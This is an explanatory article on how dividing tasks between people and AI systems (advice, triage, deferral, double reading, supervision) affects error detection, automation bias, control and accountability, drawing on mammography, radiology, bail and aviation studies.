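# How human-machine team configurations affect error detection, control and accountability

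## What are the ways to divide a task between a person and an AI system?

A human-machine configuration determines who does each part of a task, in what order, and who has the final say. A radiologist or software may read a scan alone, or the two may share the work in several ways. Engineers have studied this choice since the 1950s, first for air traffic control and later for remote-controlled machines. The same arrangements now appear in hospitals, cars, software teams, public offices and courts. The choice affects which errors get caught, who can change the result, and who must answer for it.

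Breast cancer screening is a useful running example because researchers have tried most of the arrangements on it. A clinic takes a mammogram, an X-ray of the breasts, and a reader decides whether to recall the woman for further tests or send an all-clear. About 0.5% of women screened in a typical European programme have breast cancer, according to Sossavi, Roy and Molière in *Artificial intelligence in breast cancer screening* (2026), a review of 13 studies with about a million examinations. Sensitivity is the share of cancers that the reader flags, and specificity is the share of healthy women whom the reader does not flag. In most organised European programmes, two radiologists read each mammogram, and a consensus or arbitration step usually settles the cases that either of them flags, according to *How much radiologist time can be saved by implementing AI*.

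### From a list of abilities to levels and stages

The field began with a list in Fitts's report *Human engineering for an effective air-navigation and traffic-control system* (1951). Six of its eleven statements describe things people did better than the machines of the day, including perceiving patterns of light or sound, improvising, and exercising judgment. The other five describe strengths of machines, such as routine repetition, fast and forceful response, and computation. A designer who applied the list literally would give each function to whichever side performs it better. In 1951, a person would have been assigned to read a mammogram, because the list counted pattern perception as a human strength. Fitts and his co-authors warned that nobody could foresee what later machines would do.

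*Why the Fitts list has persisted throughout the history of function allocation* (De Winter and Dodou, 2011) defends the list as a fair approximation of how automation proceeds, on the grounds that it makes sense to automate what machines do better than people. The paper also reports the objections that the list ignores tasks that both sides or neither side does well, and that it fixes the division once, with no room for handing work back and forth. Dekker and Woods, critics of the list, argued that a computer does not simply replace a human weakness, because it also creates new human strengths and weaknesses. For example, a radiologist who reads only the mammograms that software flags as suspicious has a different job from one who reads them all.

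*Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators* (Sheridan and Verplank, 1978) deals with underwater vehicles that a person operates remotely with a computer's help. Engineers took a ten-level scale of automation from this work. At the lowest level, the person does everything. Over the next few levels, the computer offers options and then recommends one. In the middle, it acts once the person approves, and one level higher it acts unless the person stops it in time. Near the top, it acts first and reports afterwards, and at the tenth level it acts without involving the person.

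One scale is too coarse for a task with several parts. Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000), in *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*, therefore split a task into four stages, each of which a designer can automate to a different degree:

- **Information acquisition:** taking the mammogram and putting it on the screen.
- **Information analysis:** marking suspicious areas and giving them a score.
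- **Decision and action selection:** choosing between recall and all-clear.
- **Action implementation:** sending the letter.

Software that only marks suspicious areas is highly automated at the second stage and hardly at all at the third. The stages don't cover who looks first or whether two readers judge the case independently, both of which matter a great deal in practice.

### One mammogram, eight configurations

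| Configuration | What happens to the mammogram | Who can change the result |
|---|---|---|
| Person alone | A radiologist reads the images and decides. | The radiologist |
| AI alone | The software scores the images, and a preset threshold turns the score into a recall or an all-clear. | Nobody in the single case; whoever sets the threshold can change later ones |
| AI-advised decision | The radiologist sees the images with the AI's marks and score, then decides. | The radiologist |
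| AI draft with human review | The software produces a finished report. The radiologist compares it with the images and signs, edits or rejects it. | The radiologist, who has to step in to change it |
| Independent double reading | A radiologist and the software judge the images without seeing each other's answer. Another radiologist settles disagreements. | The arbitrating radiologist |
| Triage | The software scores the images first, and the score decides how many radiologists read them. | The radiologists who receive the case, if any do |
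| Deferral | The software answers the clear cases and passes the unclear ones to a radiologist without an answer. | The radiologist, for the unclear cases only |
| Supervision | The software reads the images and issues results. A radiologist watches and may step in. | The radiologist, if the problem comes to light in time |

In both AI-advised decisions and the review of AI drafts, the radiologist sees the AI's answer and has the last word. Advice has no effect until the radiologist makes a decision, whereas a draft is already complete and needs only a signature to go out. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (Faas, Kerstan and colleagues, 2025) describes workshops on the second kind of task, in which psychologists and computer scientists had 20 minutes to check a language model's grades for 82 exam answers, or less than 15 seconds per answer. Participants often tried to check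 every one and found this approach ineffective and frustrating. A radiologist with a long queue of drafted reports would face similar time pressure.

In independent double reading, the software's power depends on how disagreements are resolved. Most of the double-reading studies in the review by Sossavi and colleagues send disagreements to a human arbitrator. Two include a simpler rule under which either reader can trigger a recall, so the software can recall a woman and no radiologist can overrule it. *Assessing artificial intelligence in breast screening with stratified results* evaluates a more cautious variant in which the software replaces the second human reader only when it and the first reader would both give the all-clear. The software can also serve as a third reader alongside two radiologists. Lehnen, Polenske and colleagues (2026) tested this in Germany in *AI software as a third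 reader in breast cancer screening*, where a top risk score sent the case to a consensus conference even if neither radiologist had seen a problem.

Triage varies even more. In the Swedish randomised trial MASAI, which Sossavi and colleagues include, at least one radiologist read every mammogram. Mammograms scored 1 to 7 went to one radiologist without AI marks, those scored 8 or 9 to one radiologist with marks, and those scored 10 to two radiologists with marks. MASAI therefore combined triage with AI-advised decisions. Gate-keeper schemes instead clear low-scoring examinations automatically, which removed between 20% and 70% of examinations from human reading in the studies that tried this. No radiologist can then notice a cancer that the software missed in that group.

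Deferral overlaps with triage, because passing a case to a person also sorts it. Deferral differs in that the software answers some cases itself and gives no answer on the rest. In one German simulation in the same review, covering 82,851 examinations, the software cleared those it scored as confidently normal, recalled those it scored as confidently abnormal, and left the rest to a single radiologist.

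Four of the 13 studies include AI working alone, but only as a benchmark. Sossavi and colleagues left those results out of their pooled analysis because the arrangement had no direct counterpart in clinics. Health economists have nevertheless begun to model it. *Cost Effectiveness Analysis of an AI-Assisted Breast Cancer Screening Programme in Singapore* includes a strategy in which the software makes the initial reading without a human reader.

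None of the 13 studies tested supervision, which is more familiar from driving. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) describes supervision as monitoring a system and intervening when its operation or output requires it. For mammograms, a radiologist could monitor recall rates and a sample of cases, with the power to stop the system if the figures drift. The radiologist may notice a general decline in quality but never see an individual mammogram that the system misread.

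### Names for the errors

A wrong AI answer can lead a person into two kinds of error. A commission error is acting on a wrong machine output, as when a radiologist recalls a woman for more tests because the software marked a harmless shadow. An omission error is missing a problem because the machine did not flag it, as when a radiologist passes over a visible tumour that the software left unmarked.

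Automation bias, the tendency to give a machine's output too much weight relative to other evidence, can produce either error. For example, a radiologist may notice a distortion in the tissue but drop a well-founded suspicion because the AI score is low. Under-reliance is the reverse, rejecting or discounting correct machine output, as when a radiologist who has seen many false marks dismisses a true one.

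A person who changes a judgement to agree with an AI system is not necessarily biased, because the system is often right. In *Reader bias in breast cancer screening related to cancer prevalence* (Al-Bazzaz, Janicijevic and Strand, 2024), radiologists read 758 mammograms without AI, then read them again with it after a six-week break. Across the two reading positions, they withdrew 168 of their earlier alarms. The woman was healthy in 111 of those cases, so the change was an improvement, but she had cancer in the other 57. Some of these changes may be ordinary inconsistency between two readings of the same image, which the study design cannot separate from the influence of the AI.

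Two rates describe how well a person reviews an AI's answers. The correction rate is the share of the AI's wrong answers that the person corrects. If the AI misjudges 40 of 1,000 mammograms and the radiologist corrects 10 of them, the correction rate is 25%. The false override rate is the share of the AI's right answers that the person changes to wrong ones. If the same radiologist wrongly changes 48 of the 960 right answers, the false override rate is only 5%, but the total number of errors rises from 40 to 78. Whether review helps therefore depends on both rates and on how often the AI is wrong.

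Real cases are harder to score. Warren, Venton and colleagues (2026), in *Impact of using artificial intelligence as a second reader in breast screening*, replaced the second reader with AI in the records of 50,000 women from two British screening centres and had pairs of readers arbitrate. Arbitration raised specificity in the AI arm from 88.2% to 96.8%, so the readers corrected many wrong recalls. They also overruled the AI on 93 women it had correctly recalled. Most of these women's cancers were found between screening rounds or at the next round, three years later.

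All 93 were false overrides if the only question is whether the woman should have been recalled. But experts had marked the true location of the cancer for 84 of the women, and in 36 of those cases the AI had marked the wrong place, so the arbitrators had good reason to reject what it showed them. In 24 cases, the AI had marked only the cancer, which looks much more like under-reliance.

### Better than whom?

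Augmentation means the person with AI does better than the person alone. Synergy means the person with AI does better than both the person alone and the AI alone. If a radiologist makes 10 errors alone and 8 with software, that is augmentation. It is also synergy if the software alone makes 9 errors, but not if it makes 7.

With the mammograms that Al-Bazzaz and colleagues used, the results depend heavily on the comparison. Half of the 758 women had cancer, and a mammogram counts as flagged in the table if either of two human readers flagged it. The last column gives the total of missed cancers and false alarms.

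| Who read the mammograms | Cancers flagged (of 379) | Healthy women left unflagged (of 379) | Total errors |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Original screening radiologists | 241 | 362 | 155 |
| Study radiologists without AI | 318 | 253 | 187 |
| Study radiologists with AI | 295 | 322 | 141 |
| AI alone | 261 | 364 | 133 |

The radiologists in the study made 46 fewer errors with AI than without it, but 8 more than the AI alone, so there was no synergy. Both comparisons reverse if only missed cancers count, because the radiologists with AI missed more cancers than they did unaided and fewer than the AI did. Adding the errors together treats a missed cancer and a false alarm as equally bad, which few patients would accept. Half the cases were cancers, so misses also have far more weight in the total than they would in ordinary screening.

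Even the baseline of a person working alone varies with the setting. The original radiologists read the same mammograms in routine screening, where cancer is rare, and flagged far fewer of them than the study readers did. Al-Bazzaz and colleagues think the study readers gradually noticed how many cancers were on the list and became more willing to flag mammograms. Measured against the original readings, the reduction in errors from adding AI falls from 46 to 14, although the original readers also had patient histories that the study readers lacked.

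Many evaluations report only some of these comparisons. *ESR Essentials*, a set of recommendations from the European Society of Breast Imaging, cites a reader study in which AI support raised sensitivity from 83% to 86% and specificity from 77% to 79%. It also reports that the same AI alone outperformed 61% of 101 radiologists in other datasets. The reader study establishes augmentation, but without the AI's own score on the same images, it does not show whether there was synergy.

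The choice of baseline depends on the decision. A clinic considering the software should compare the new arrangement with its present practice, which in much of Europe means two radiologists. A comparison with the AI alone is needed to tell whether the radiologist still improves the result. Some human roles don't require synergy, which Gaube and colleagues count as the most demanding form of effective oversight, above detecting errors and taking over when the system fails.

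### Control and accountability

Control is the ability to notice that an outcome is going wrong and the authority, time and means to change it. Faas and colleagues cite a stricter test from Sterz and others, which sets four conditions for an effective overseer. An override button would give a radiologist the power to stop a wrong letter (causal power), but the radiologist would also need enough knowledge to recognise that the letter is wrong (epistemic access), enough energy to act (self-control) and the motivation to do the job properly (fitting intentions).

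Accountability is the duty to explain an outcome and bear its moral, professional or legal consequences. A person can be accountable for an outcome while having almost no control over it. The National Research Council's *Supervisory Control Systems* (1983) described jobs that gave operators "very high levels of responsibility and very little to do". *Task partitioning effects in semi-automated human–machine system performance* (2014) warned against turning active controllers into passive monitors whom society still holds responsible. A radiologist who must answer for a whole day's results, including automatic all-clears on images that no human opened, is in that position. Madeleine Clare Elish calls such a position a moral crumple zone when the person in it is blamed for a failure.

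Control without accountability is easier to overlook. Suppose an engineer at the software company monitors results from many clinics, sees that the system is missing small tumours, and has the authority to lower the threshold for recall. The engineer can change thousands of future readings, more than any radiologist can. If the engineer leaves the threshold unchanged, a woman whose cancer the system missed will probably take her questions to the clinic, where the radiologist may not know that anyone could have changed the setting.

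## Does a person with AI make fewer errors than either alone?

People usually make fewer errors with an AI system than without one, which is called augmentation. On average, however, the person and the AI together make more errors than the more accurate of the two would alone. Whether they achieve synergy, meaning fewer errors together than either makes alone, depends on the task and on whether the person or the AI was more accurate to begin with.

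*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 370 results from 106 experiments that appeared between January 2020 and June 2023. Each experiment measured people alone, the AI alone and the two together. Participants included doctors, students and paid online workers, and the AI systems were all older than the ones people use now. The meta-analysis expresses each difference as Hedges' g, the gap between two average scores divided by the spread of individual scores. By convention, a g of about 0.2 is small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large. A negative value means the person with AI did worse.

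| Comparison for the person with AI | Hedges' g | 95% interval |
|---|---:|---:|
| Against the person alone | 0.64 | 0.53 to 0.74 |
| Against the better of the two | −0.23 | −0.39 to −0.07 |
| Against the better of the two, where the person is better alone | 0.46 | 0.28 to 0.66 |
| Against the better of the two, where the AI is better alone | −0.54 | −0.71 to −0.37 |
| Against the better of the two, decision tasks | −0.27 | −0.44 to −0.10 |
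| Against the better of the two, creation tasks | 0.19 | −0.09 to 0.48 |

The result depends heavily on whether the person or the AI is better alone. In one set of experiments in the meta-analysis, people from the same pool did different tasks with AI that was right 73% of the time. They spotted fake hotel reviews with 55% accuracy alone and 69% with the AI, so they would have done better to accept every answer it gave. At classifying birds, they scored 81% alone and 90% with the AI, clearly better than either alone. Vaccaro and colleagues suspect that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to overrule the AI. This hypothesis is plausible, but they proposed it after seeing the results.

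The difference between decision and creation tasks is less certain. In decision tasks, which supply about 85% of the results, people choose from fixed options, such as recall or all-clear. In creation tasks, they produce something open-ended, such as a text or an image. The average for creation tasks is positive, but it is based on only 34 results and its interval includes zero. The difference between the two kinds of task is still statistically significant. One possible reason for it is that creative work includes a lot of routine filling-in, which a person can hand to the AI while keeping the parts that need insight.

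In more than 95% of the systems, the person saw the AI's output and then made the final decision. The meta-analysis therefore mostly covers AI-advised decisions and provides little evidence about triage, deferral or independent double reading. Only three experiments assigned the person and the AI separate parts of the task in advance. Their average effect was g = 0.22, with an interval from −0.42 to 0.87, which is too wide to support any conclusion.

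Results also vary widely around the pooled averages. Almost all of the spread in the synergy results (97.7%) comes from differences between studies, and the factors in the table explain only part of it. Vaccaro and colleagues add that the tasks researchers chose may not resemble the way organisations use AI, and that their own criteria excluded tasks that a person or an AI can't do alone. The benchmark is also demanding, because it uses whichever of the two scored higher in a given experiment, which a clinic choosing between a radiologist and new software may not know in advance. When the two scores are close, picking the higher one also slightly overstates the benchmark, because both scores are noisy.

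### How good does the reviewer have to be?

A little arithmetic explains why a person can easily make a good AI system worse. Let *a* be the AI's accuracy, *c* the correction rate and *f* the false override rate. The person leaves a share 1 − *f* of the AI's right answers alone and fixes a share *c* of its wrong ones, so the accuracy of the two together is:

*a*(1 − *f*) + (1 − *a*)*c*

The AI alone has accuracy *a*, so review helps only if the person fixes more answers than they spoil, that is, if (1 − *a*)*c* is greater than *af*. The table applies this rule to 1,000 cases.

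| AI accuracy | Correction rate | False override rate | Wrong answers fixed | Right answers spoiled | Right with review | Right without review |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 90% | 20% | 2% | 20 | 18 | 902 | 900 |
| 90% | 20% | 3% | 20 | 27 | 893 | 900 |
| 99% | 20% | 2% | 2 | about 20 | about 972 | 990 |

When an AI is right 90% of the time, a change of one percentage point in the false override rate determines whether review is worthwhile. A reviewer who adds two right answers at that accuracy would, with the same skill, remove about 18 when the AI is right 99% of the time, because there are fewer mistakes to fix and more right answers to spoil.

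As a ratio, the rule is that *c*/*f* must exceed *a*/(1 − *a*). The correction rate must be more than 9 times the false override rate at 90% accuracy, and more than 99 times at 99%. A reviewer who corrected every mistake of the 99% accurate system would still increase total errors if they wrongly changed more than about 1% of its right answers.

The AI was 73% accurate on both the hotel reviews and the birds, but the formula shows that people must have handled its answers differently in the two tasks. They must have corrected at least 63% of its wrong answers on the birds to raise accuracy to 90%. On the hotel reviews, where accuracy fell to 69%, they must have changed at least 5% of its right answers to wrong ones, and more if they also corrected some mistakes.

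The formula, like the error totals for the mammograms, gives a missed cancer and a false alarm the same weight. It also treats *c* and *f* as fixed, although correction rates can fall after people see the AI's answer, as the next section describes.

### Can people learn when to overrule the AI?

Both rates depend on how well a person can tell the AI's mistakes from its right answers. Most participants in these experiments had little chance to learn how. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* (Berger, Burton and colleagues, 2026) reviewed all 74 papers behind the meta-analysis. In the typical study, people did about 30 cases in a single session, without practice, and never found out which answers were correct. Only 10 of the papers included conditions in which participants learned the right answer after each case.

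Synergy was somewhat higher with feedback, by an estimated 0.34 in g, but the interval ran from −0.01 to 0.69 and Berger and colleagues call the result tentative. The pattern was stronger where the AI also explained its answers. With explanations but no feedback, synergy was clearly negative, at −0.31. With both, it was 0.30, although that estimate comes from only 24 results and its interval includes zero. Explanations are hard to use if people never find out whether they led to the right answer, which may help explain why they made no significant difference on average in the original meta-analysis.

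None of the studies randomly assigned participants to receive feedback or not, so the difference could have another cause. For example, the studies that offered feedback may have used tasks on which people do better. Berger and colleagues checked for this by adding each of the original study characteristics to their model in turn. The direction of the effect did not change, but only an experiment can show whether feedback caused the difference.

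Good feedback is also scarce in many of the jobs where AI advice matters most. Berger and colleagues note that people learn little from feedback that is noisy or delayed. In breast screening, a cancer that a reader missed may go undetected until the next round, years later. By then the reader has seen thousands of other mammograms and the clinic may have replaced the software.

### Why better advice didn't help radiologists

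In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026) studied what goes wrong when professionals receive AI advice. They asked 227 radiologists to read chest X-rays of past patients under four conditions: with the X-ray alone, with AI predictions added, with the patient's clinical history added, and with both added. The radiologists estimated the probability that each abnormality was present and said whether the patient needed treatment or follow-up. Some radiologists read the same patients' X-rays both with and without the AI, so the researchers could see how the advice changed a radiologist's judgement of the same case.

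The AI, an academic system from 2019, used only the X-ray image. Its predictions were more accurate than those of 78% of the radiologists. Optimally combining the radiologists' judgements with the AI's raised that figure to 86%, so the radiologists still had something to add. Accuracy here means agreement with five experienced chest radiologists, because most of these abnormalities have no definitive test.

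Yet the AI predictions did not improve the radiologists' average accuracy. Clinical history did, reducing the average distance from the expert answer by 4%. When radiologists saw the AI's predictions, they moved their own about 18% closer to the AI's and took about 4% longer per case. The researchers randomly offered some participants bonuses for accuracy, but these made no significant difference.

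The average was flat because gains and losses cancelled out. AI advice helped when the AI was confident that an abnormality was absent, and hurt when its prediction was uncertain. It also helped radiologists who were unsure, and hurt those who were already confident, usually correctly, that nothing was there. Additional information should never hurt someone who uses it properly, because they can always ignore it. The radiologists must therefore have been combining the AI's predictions with their own judgment badly.

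Agarwal and colleagues describe how a radiologist combines them with an equation in log-odds, which are the logarithm of the probability that an abnormality is present divided by the probability that it is absent:

log-odds after seeing the AI = *b* × evidence from the AI + *d* × log-odds before seeing the AI

Someone who combines the two correctly has *b* and *d* both equal to 1, and counts only what the AI's evidence adds to what they already know. The radiologists differed from this in two ways.

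The radiologists gave the AI too little weight, which is the opposite of automation bias. The estimated weights were 0.26 for the AI's advice (*b*) and 0.88 for their own reading (*d*). On its own, underweighting wastes good advice but does no harm. The radiologist adjusts in the right direction but not far enough, so any decision that changes will change for the better.

The radiologists also treated the AI's prediction as independent evidence, although it was based on the same X-ray they were reading. This mistake can move a radiologist's estimate in the wrong direction. Suppose 10% of patients have an abnormality, and a radiologist sees a shadow and puts the probability at 50%, while the AI predicts 30%. Because 30% is above the 10% average, it looks like further evidence of disease, and a radiologist who gave it full weight as independent evidence would raise the estimate to 79%. But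 the AI's lower figure is based on the same shadow, so it is probably a reason to lower the estimate.

With the low weight that Agarwal and colleagues estimated, the radiologist in this example would go up only to 59%. Giving the AI too little weight limits the damage from double-counting, so training radiologists only to trust the AI more could make some of their decisions worse.

The data fit this account well. When the AI's prediction was between 20% and 60%, radiologists on average raised their own probability estimates, although combining the two correctly would have lowered them. In about 23% of assessments, treating the AI's prediction as independent evidence would move a radiologist's estimate in the wrong direction, and AI advice made these assessments less accurate. In another 25%, it would move the estimate in the right direction without overshooting, and accuracy improved markedly.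 The remaining assessments became slightly less accurate, which cancelled most of the gain.

### Giving each case to one or the other

Agarwal and colleagues then calculated whether a radiologist alone, a radiologist with AI or the AI alone should read each X-ray. They compared the three options at each level of the AI's prediction for one common abnormality, airspace opacity. They priced a radiologist's time at $10 per case and the AI at nothing, and varied the cost of a missed diagnosis.

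Showing a radiologist the AI's prediction was rarely the best option. When the AI was confident that nothing was wrong, its advice helped radiologists, but the AI alone did even better and took none of their time. When the AI was uncertain, radiologists outperformed it and did better when they didn't see its prediction. Assigning each case to either the AI or a radiologist, rather than to both, is a form of deferral.

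If a missed diagnosis costs less than $100, the AI should decide almost every case. If a missed diagnosis is extremely costly, radiologists should take part in 51% of cases, mostly without AI advice. This arrangement would reduce the cost of errors and save about $4.90 of a radiologist's time per case, compared with having a radiologist read every X-ray unaided. But no radiologist would see the other 49% of X-rays, and the calculation does not include that loss of control.

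The result also depends heavily on radiologists continuing to combine the information incorrectly. If they combined it correctly, the calculation would assign far more cases to a radiologist with AI. The experiment did not test whether training or long experience would teach them to do so. It also considered one abnormality at a time, and radiologists may read differently when they know that the AI has passed them only the hard cases. Agarwal and colleagues leave open whether the result carries over to generative AI. Trials of deferral and triage in working clinics, covered in a later section, are a better guide to how such arrangements perform in practice.

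### When does the AI alone overtake the pair?

The radiology experiment used one AI system of fixed quality. *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration* (Amin, Bennouna and colleagues, 2026) uses a mathematical model to work out how the effects of double-counting change as the AI improves.

In the model, a person has to estimate an unknown quantity from a large pool of clues, some of which the person has and some of which the AI has. The overlap, λ, is the share of the AI's clues that the person also has. If the AI uses 100 clues and the person has 60 of them, the overlap is 0.6. The person knows how reliable each set of clues is but treats the two sets as independent, and so counts the 60 shared clues twice.

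Let τ₀ be the information available to everyone at the start, τ_H the information in the person's clues and τ_A the information in the AI's clues. With *T* standing for the sum of all three, the expected squared errors are:

- Person alone: 1/(τ₀ + τ_H)
- AI alone: 1/(τ₀ + τ_A)
- Person with AI: 1/*T* + 2λτ_A/*T*²

If there is no overlap, the last term is zero and the pair outperforms both the person alone and the AI alone. The term grows with overlap, partly because the AI adds less new information and partly because the person counts more clues twice.

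The thresholds depend on the starting values. The table below sets τ₀ and τ_H to 1, so an AI capability of 1 means the AI has as much information as the person.

| Overlap | Person alone is best | Person with AI is best | AI alone is best |
|---:|---|---|---|
| 0.45 | Never | Capability up to about 1.55 | Above about 1.55 |
| 0.67 | Capability below 0.68 | From 0.68 to about 1.10 | Above about 1.10 |
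| 0.85 | Capability below 1 | Never | Above 1 |

When the person already has less than half of the AI's information, even a weak AI helps. When they already have more than half, a weak AI makes the person worse because it adds little new information. When the overlap is very high, the best choice is always the person or the AI alone, whichever makes fewer errors.

In all three rows, the AI alone eventually outperforms the person with AI, but only because the person misuses the advice. Someone who allowed for the overlap correctly would always improve on the AI, however good it became, by adding the clues it lacks. Amin and colleagues conclude that automation will overtake the pair if AI keeps improving and people don't get better at using it. They also show that overlap stays roughly constant while the AI learns from more of the same kind of data, so waiting for a better version of the same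 system won't fix the problem. People could fix it by learning to separate what is new in the AI's answer from what they already knew, or developers could fix it by training AI systems to predict what people miss.

Agreement between sources that share no information can be very strong evidence. Amin and colleagues give the example of a disease that affects 1 in 1,000 people. A doctor and an AI system each detect 70% of cases and wrongly flag 1% of healthy people. If one of them flags a patient and the other's result is unknown, the patient has about a 6.5% chance of having the disease. If both flag the patient independently, the chance is 83%. It would be far lower if the two readers relied on the same features of the same image.

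The model is a simplification and shouldn't be read as a forecast. The person in it makes only one mistake, whereas the radiologists also gave the AI much too little weight, which would shift the thresholds. The model leaves out the cost of people's time. It also assumes that everyone knows how reliable the AI is, which is seldom true when a hospital has just started using a system. Its most useful lesson is that an AI system's accuracy when it works alone is a poor guide to how much it will help a particular person, because that depends on how much of the AI's information the person already has.

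### Judges and risk scores

Judges making bail decisions in Dane County, Wisconsin, appear to do better than the machine that advises them. Soon after an arrest, a judge decides whether to release the defendant on a signature bond, which requires no deposit, or to demand cash bail. A formula called the Public Safety Assessment uses the defendant's age and criminal record to predict whether they will miss a court date, commit a new crime or commit a violent one. The court's system turns these predictions into a recommendation. The formula is a simple scoring rule, much cruder than a modern AI system.

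Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2024), in *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, analysed 1,891 cases in which it was randomly decided whether the judge saw a formula's recommendation on cash bail. Seeing the recommendation raised the share of decisions that matched it only slightly, from about 70% to about 75%. Where the judge and the formula differed, the formula was usually harsher. In the cases where the judge did not see the recommendation, the judge released 195 people for whom the formula would have advised cash bail and required cash bail from 89 for whom it would not.

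It is hard to measure whether these decisions were right, because when the judge demands cash bail, nobody can observe how the person would have behaved on a signature bond. Random assignment still makes it possible to compare the judge's errors with and without the score. The share of people who would behave well on a signature bond should be the same in both groups. So if fewer people in one group were released on a signature bond and behaved well, the judge must have demanded bail from more people in that group who didn't need it. The researchers can therefore calculate the difference in error rates using only the people released on signature bonds, even though they can't calculate either error rate by itself.

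The judge made about as many errors with the recommendation as without it, with no significant difference between the two. The formula alone would have done worse than the judge at predicting missed court dates and violent crime, mainly because it would have demanded cash bail from more people who would have behaved well. Replacing the judge with a large language model also gave worse results. No court let the formula decide, so the comparison with the formula alone relies on upper and lower limits for the missing outcomes. These limits were narrow enough to favour the judge.

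The results come from interim data, and Ben-Michael and colleagues present them as an illustration of their method. They also define a correct decision narrowly, as demanding cash bail from people who would otherwise misbehave and releasing everyone else. A judge also has to weigh other things, including the harm jail does to someone who can't pay.

Even so, the result doesn't fit the pattern in the meta-analysis, where people who were better than the AI usually gained from its advice. One possible reason is that the advice contained too little new information to help, however well the judge used it. The formula relies on age and criminal record, and a judge with the case file probably knows most of that already.

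More recent evidence from the courts is consistent with this. In *Man and machine*, Dyevre (2026) reviews research on risk assessment in criminal justice and finds that AI aids have so far had at most modest effects on pretrial and sentencing decisions. A more accurate risk score can reduce errors only if it changes decisions that judges would otherwise get wrong.

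## Do people catch the AI's mistakes once they have seen its answer?

People catch some of an AI system's mistakes after seeing its answer, but they often get fewer of those cases right than they would have on their own. Their overall accuracy can still stay the same or rise, because they also adopt more of the AI's right answers. It is hard to tell how many of the missed mistakes are due to automation bias, because the cases an AI system gets wrong are often hard for people too, and someone with little experience may be right to defer to a system that is usually correct.

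### A computer aid in a flight simulator

In the founding experiment, reported in *Does automation bias decision-making?* (Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, 1999), 80 students did a simulated flight task, half of them with a computer aid. *Automation*, a report to NASA by Skitka, describes what appears to be the same experiment in more detail. Each student used a joystick to keep a marker on a moving target while watching a map and four gauges. They also had to press a button whenever a gauge entered its red zone or the aircraft passed a marked point on the map. The aid announced these events and told the student what to do.

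The aid failed on 12 of 100 events. It gave no prompt on six of them, and on the other six it gave an instruction that the gauges or map contradicted. The students knew that the aid could fail and that the gauges and map were always accurate.

| Events | Measure | With the aid | Without the aid |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| 6 with no prompt | Events missed (omission errors) | 2.44 (41%) | 0.18 (3%) |
| 6 with a wrong prompt | Wrong instructions followed (commission errors) | 3.92 (65%) | No comparison |
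| 88 with a right prompt | Correct responses | 83.03 | 71.85 |
| All 100 | Correct responses | 88.67 | 83.68 |

Both groups faced the same six events without a prompt, so the aid is the most likely reason for the extra omission errors. The students without the aid scored almost perfectly on these events partly because any button press, even the wrong one, counted as noticing the event. The commission errors have no baseline because the students without the aid received no wrong instructions. Only one student with the aid made no commission errors, and almost a quarter followed all six wrong instructions.

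In the NASA report, the students with the aid outperformed those without it over the 100 events as a whole. According to the abstract of the 1999 paper, the students without the aid did better, which is true of the events on which the aid failed. The students with the aid corrected about 5.6 of its 12 failures, a correction rate of 47%, and responded wrongly to about 5 of the 88 events on which it was right, a false override rate of about 6%. These corrections and errors nearly cancelled out, so the group's average score of 88.67 was almost the same as the 88 a student would have scored by obeying every prompt.

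The students who felt that the aid had taken over responsibility for the gauges and map made more errors of both kinds. They may have checked less because they thought of checking as the computer's job. Overconfidence in the aid doesn't seem to explain the errors, since the students thought it detected about 81% of events when it actually detected 94%.

Trained pilots made similar mistakes. Aviation Today's *Safety in avionics blindly following the computer* (2000) describes simulated flights in which the cockpit display showed a false engine fire warning. The researchers had reminded the pilots of five other signs of fire they could check. Nearly all the pilots shut down an engine anyway, although they said afterwards that the message alone was not enough to diagnose a fire.

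In a follow-up experiment with 144 students, Skitka found that two-person crews watching the same prompts made about as many omission and commission errors as people working alone.

### Radiologists and wrong suggestions

Medical studies have found that radiologists are much less accurate when the software is wrong than when it is right. Dratsch, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Automation Bias in Mammography*, asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, a standard scale for how suspicious a breast image looks. Each mammogram came with a suggested category that the radiologists believed came from an AI system, but the researchers had simulated the system. The first 10 suggestions were correct, which gave the radiologists a reason to trust it, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

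| Average experience with mammograms | Radiologists | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when it was wrong |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 5 months | 11 | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| 13 months | 11 | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Almost 11 years | 5 | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The radiologists never read the mammograms without suggestions, a limitation stated in the paper, according to Diagnostic Imaging's *What a New Study Reveals About AI, Bias and Mammography Assessment*. The gap between the last two columns may therefore include accuracy gained from right suggestions as well as accuracy lost to wrong ones. For example, if the most experienced radiologists would have rated 65% of the mammograms correctly on their own, right suggestions would account for about 17 points of the 37-point gap in the table and wrong ones for about 20. The 12 mammograms with wrong suggestions may also have been harder than the rest.

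The differences between the rows are easier to interpret, because all three groups read the same mammograms. The most experienced radiologists corrected more than twice as many wrong suggestions as the least experienced, although the most experienced group had only five members. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of AI and clinical reasoning, notes that the AI's 12 errors in 40 cases is far above the error rate of systems in clinical use. Radiologists who see fewer mistakes might trust a system more, or they might have less reason to overrule it.

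In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* (Kim, Schramm and colleagues, 2025), nine readers looked for aneurysms (bulges in the wall of a blood vessel) on 20 brain scans. Each read every scan once with commercial AI software and once without it, at least four weeks apart. The software had marked at least one normal vessel as an aneurysm on half of the scans.

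These false marks strongly influenced the three least experienced readers, who had at most a year of neuroradiology experience. Without AI, they rated the vessel as certainly normal in 19 of 30 readings. With the false mark, they did so in only 7, and they recommended a follow-up MRI scan 21 times instead of 9. The three most experienced readers rated the vessel as certainly normal in 19 of 30 readings both with and without the false mark.

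Yet the least experienced readers also gained the most from the software. They found 69% of the aneurysms without it and all of them with it. Their specificity fell from 81% to 66%, but this difference was not statistically significant in such a small study. Across all nine readers, using AI increased the number of aneurysms found, left specificity unchanged and reduced the time taken by about a quarter.

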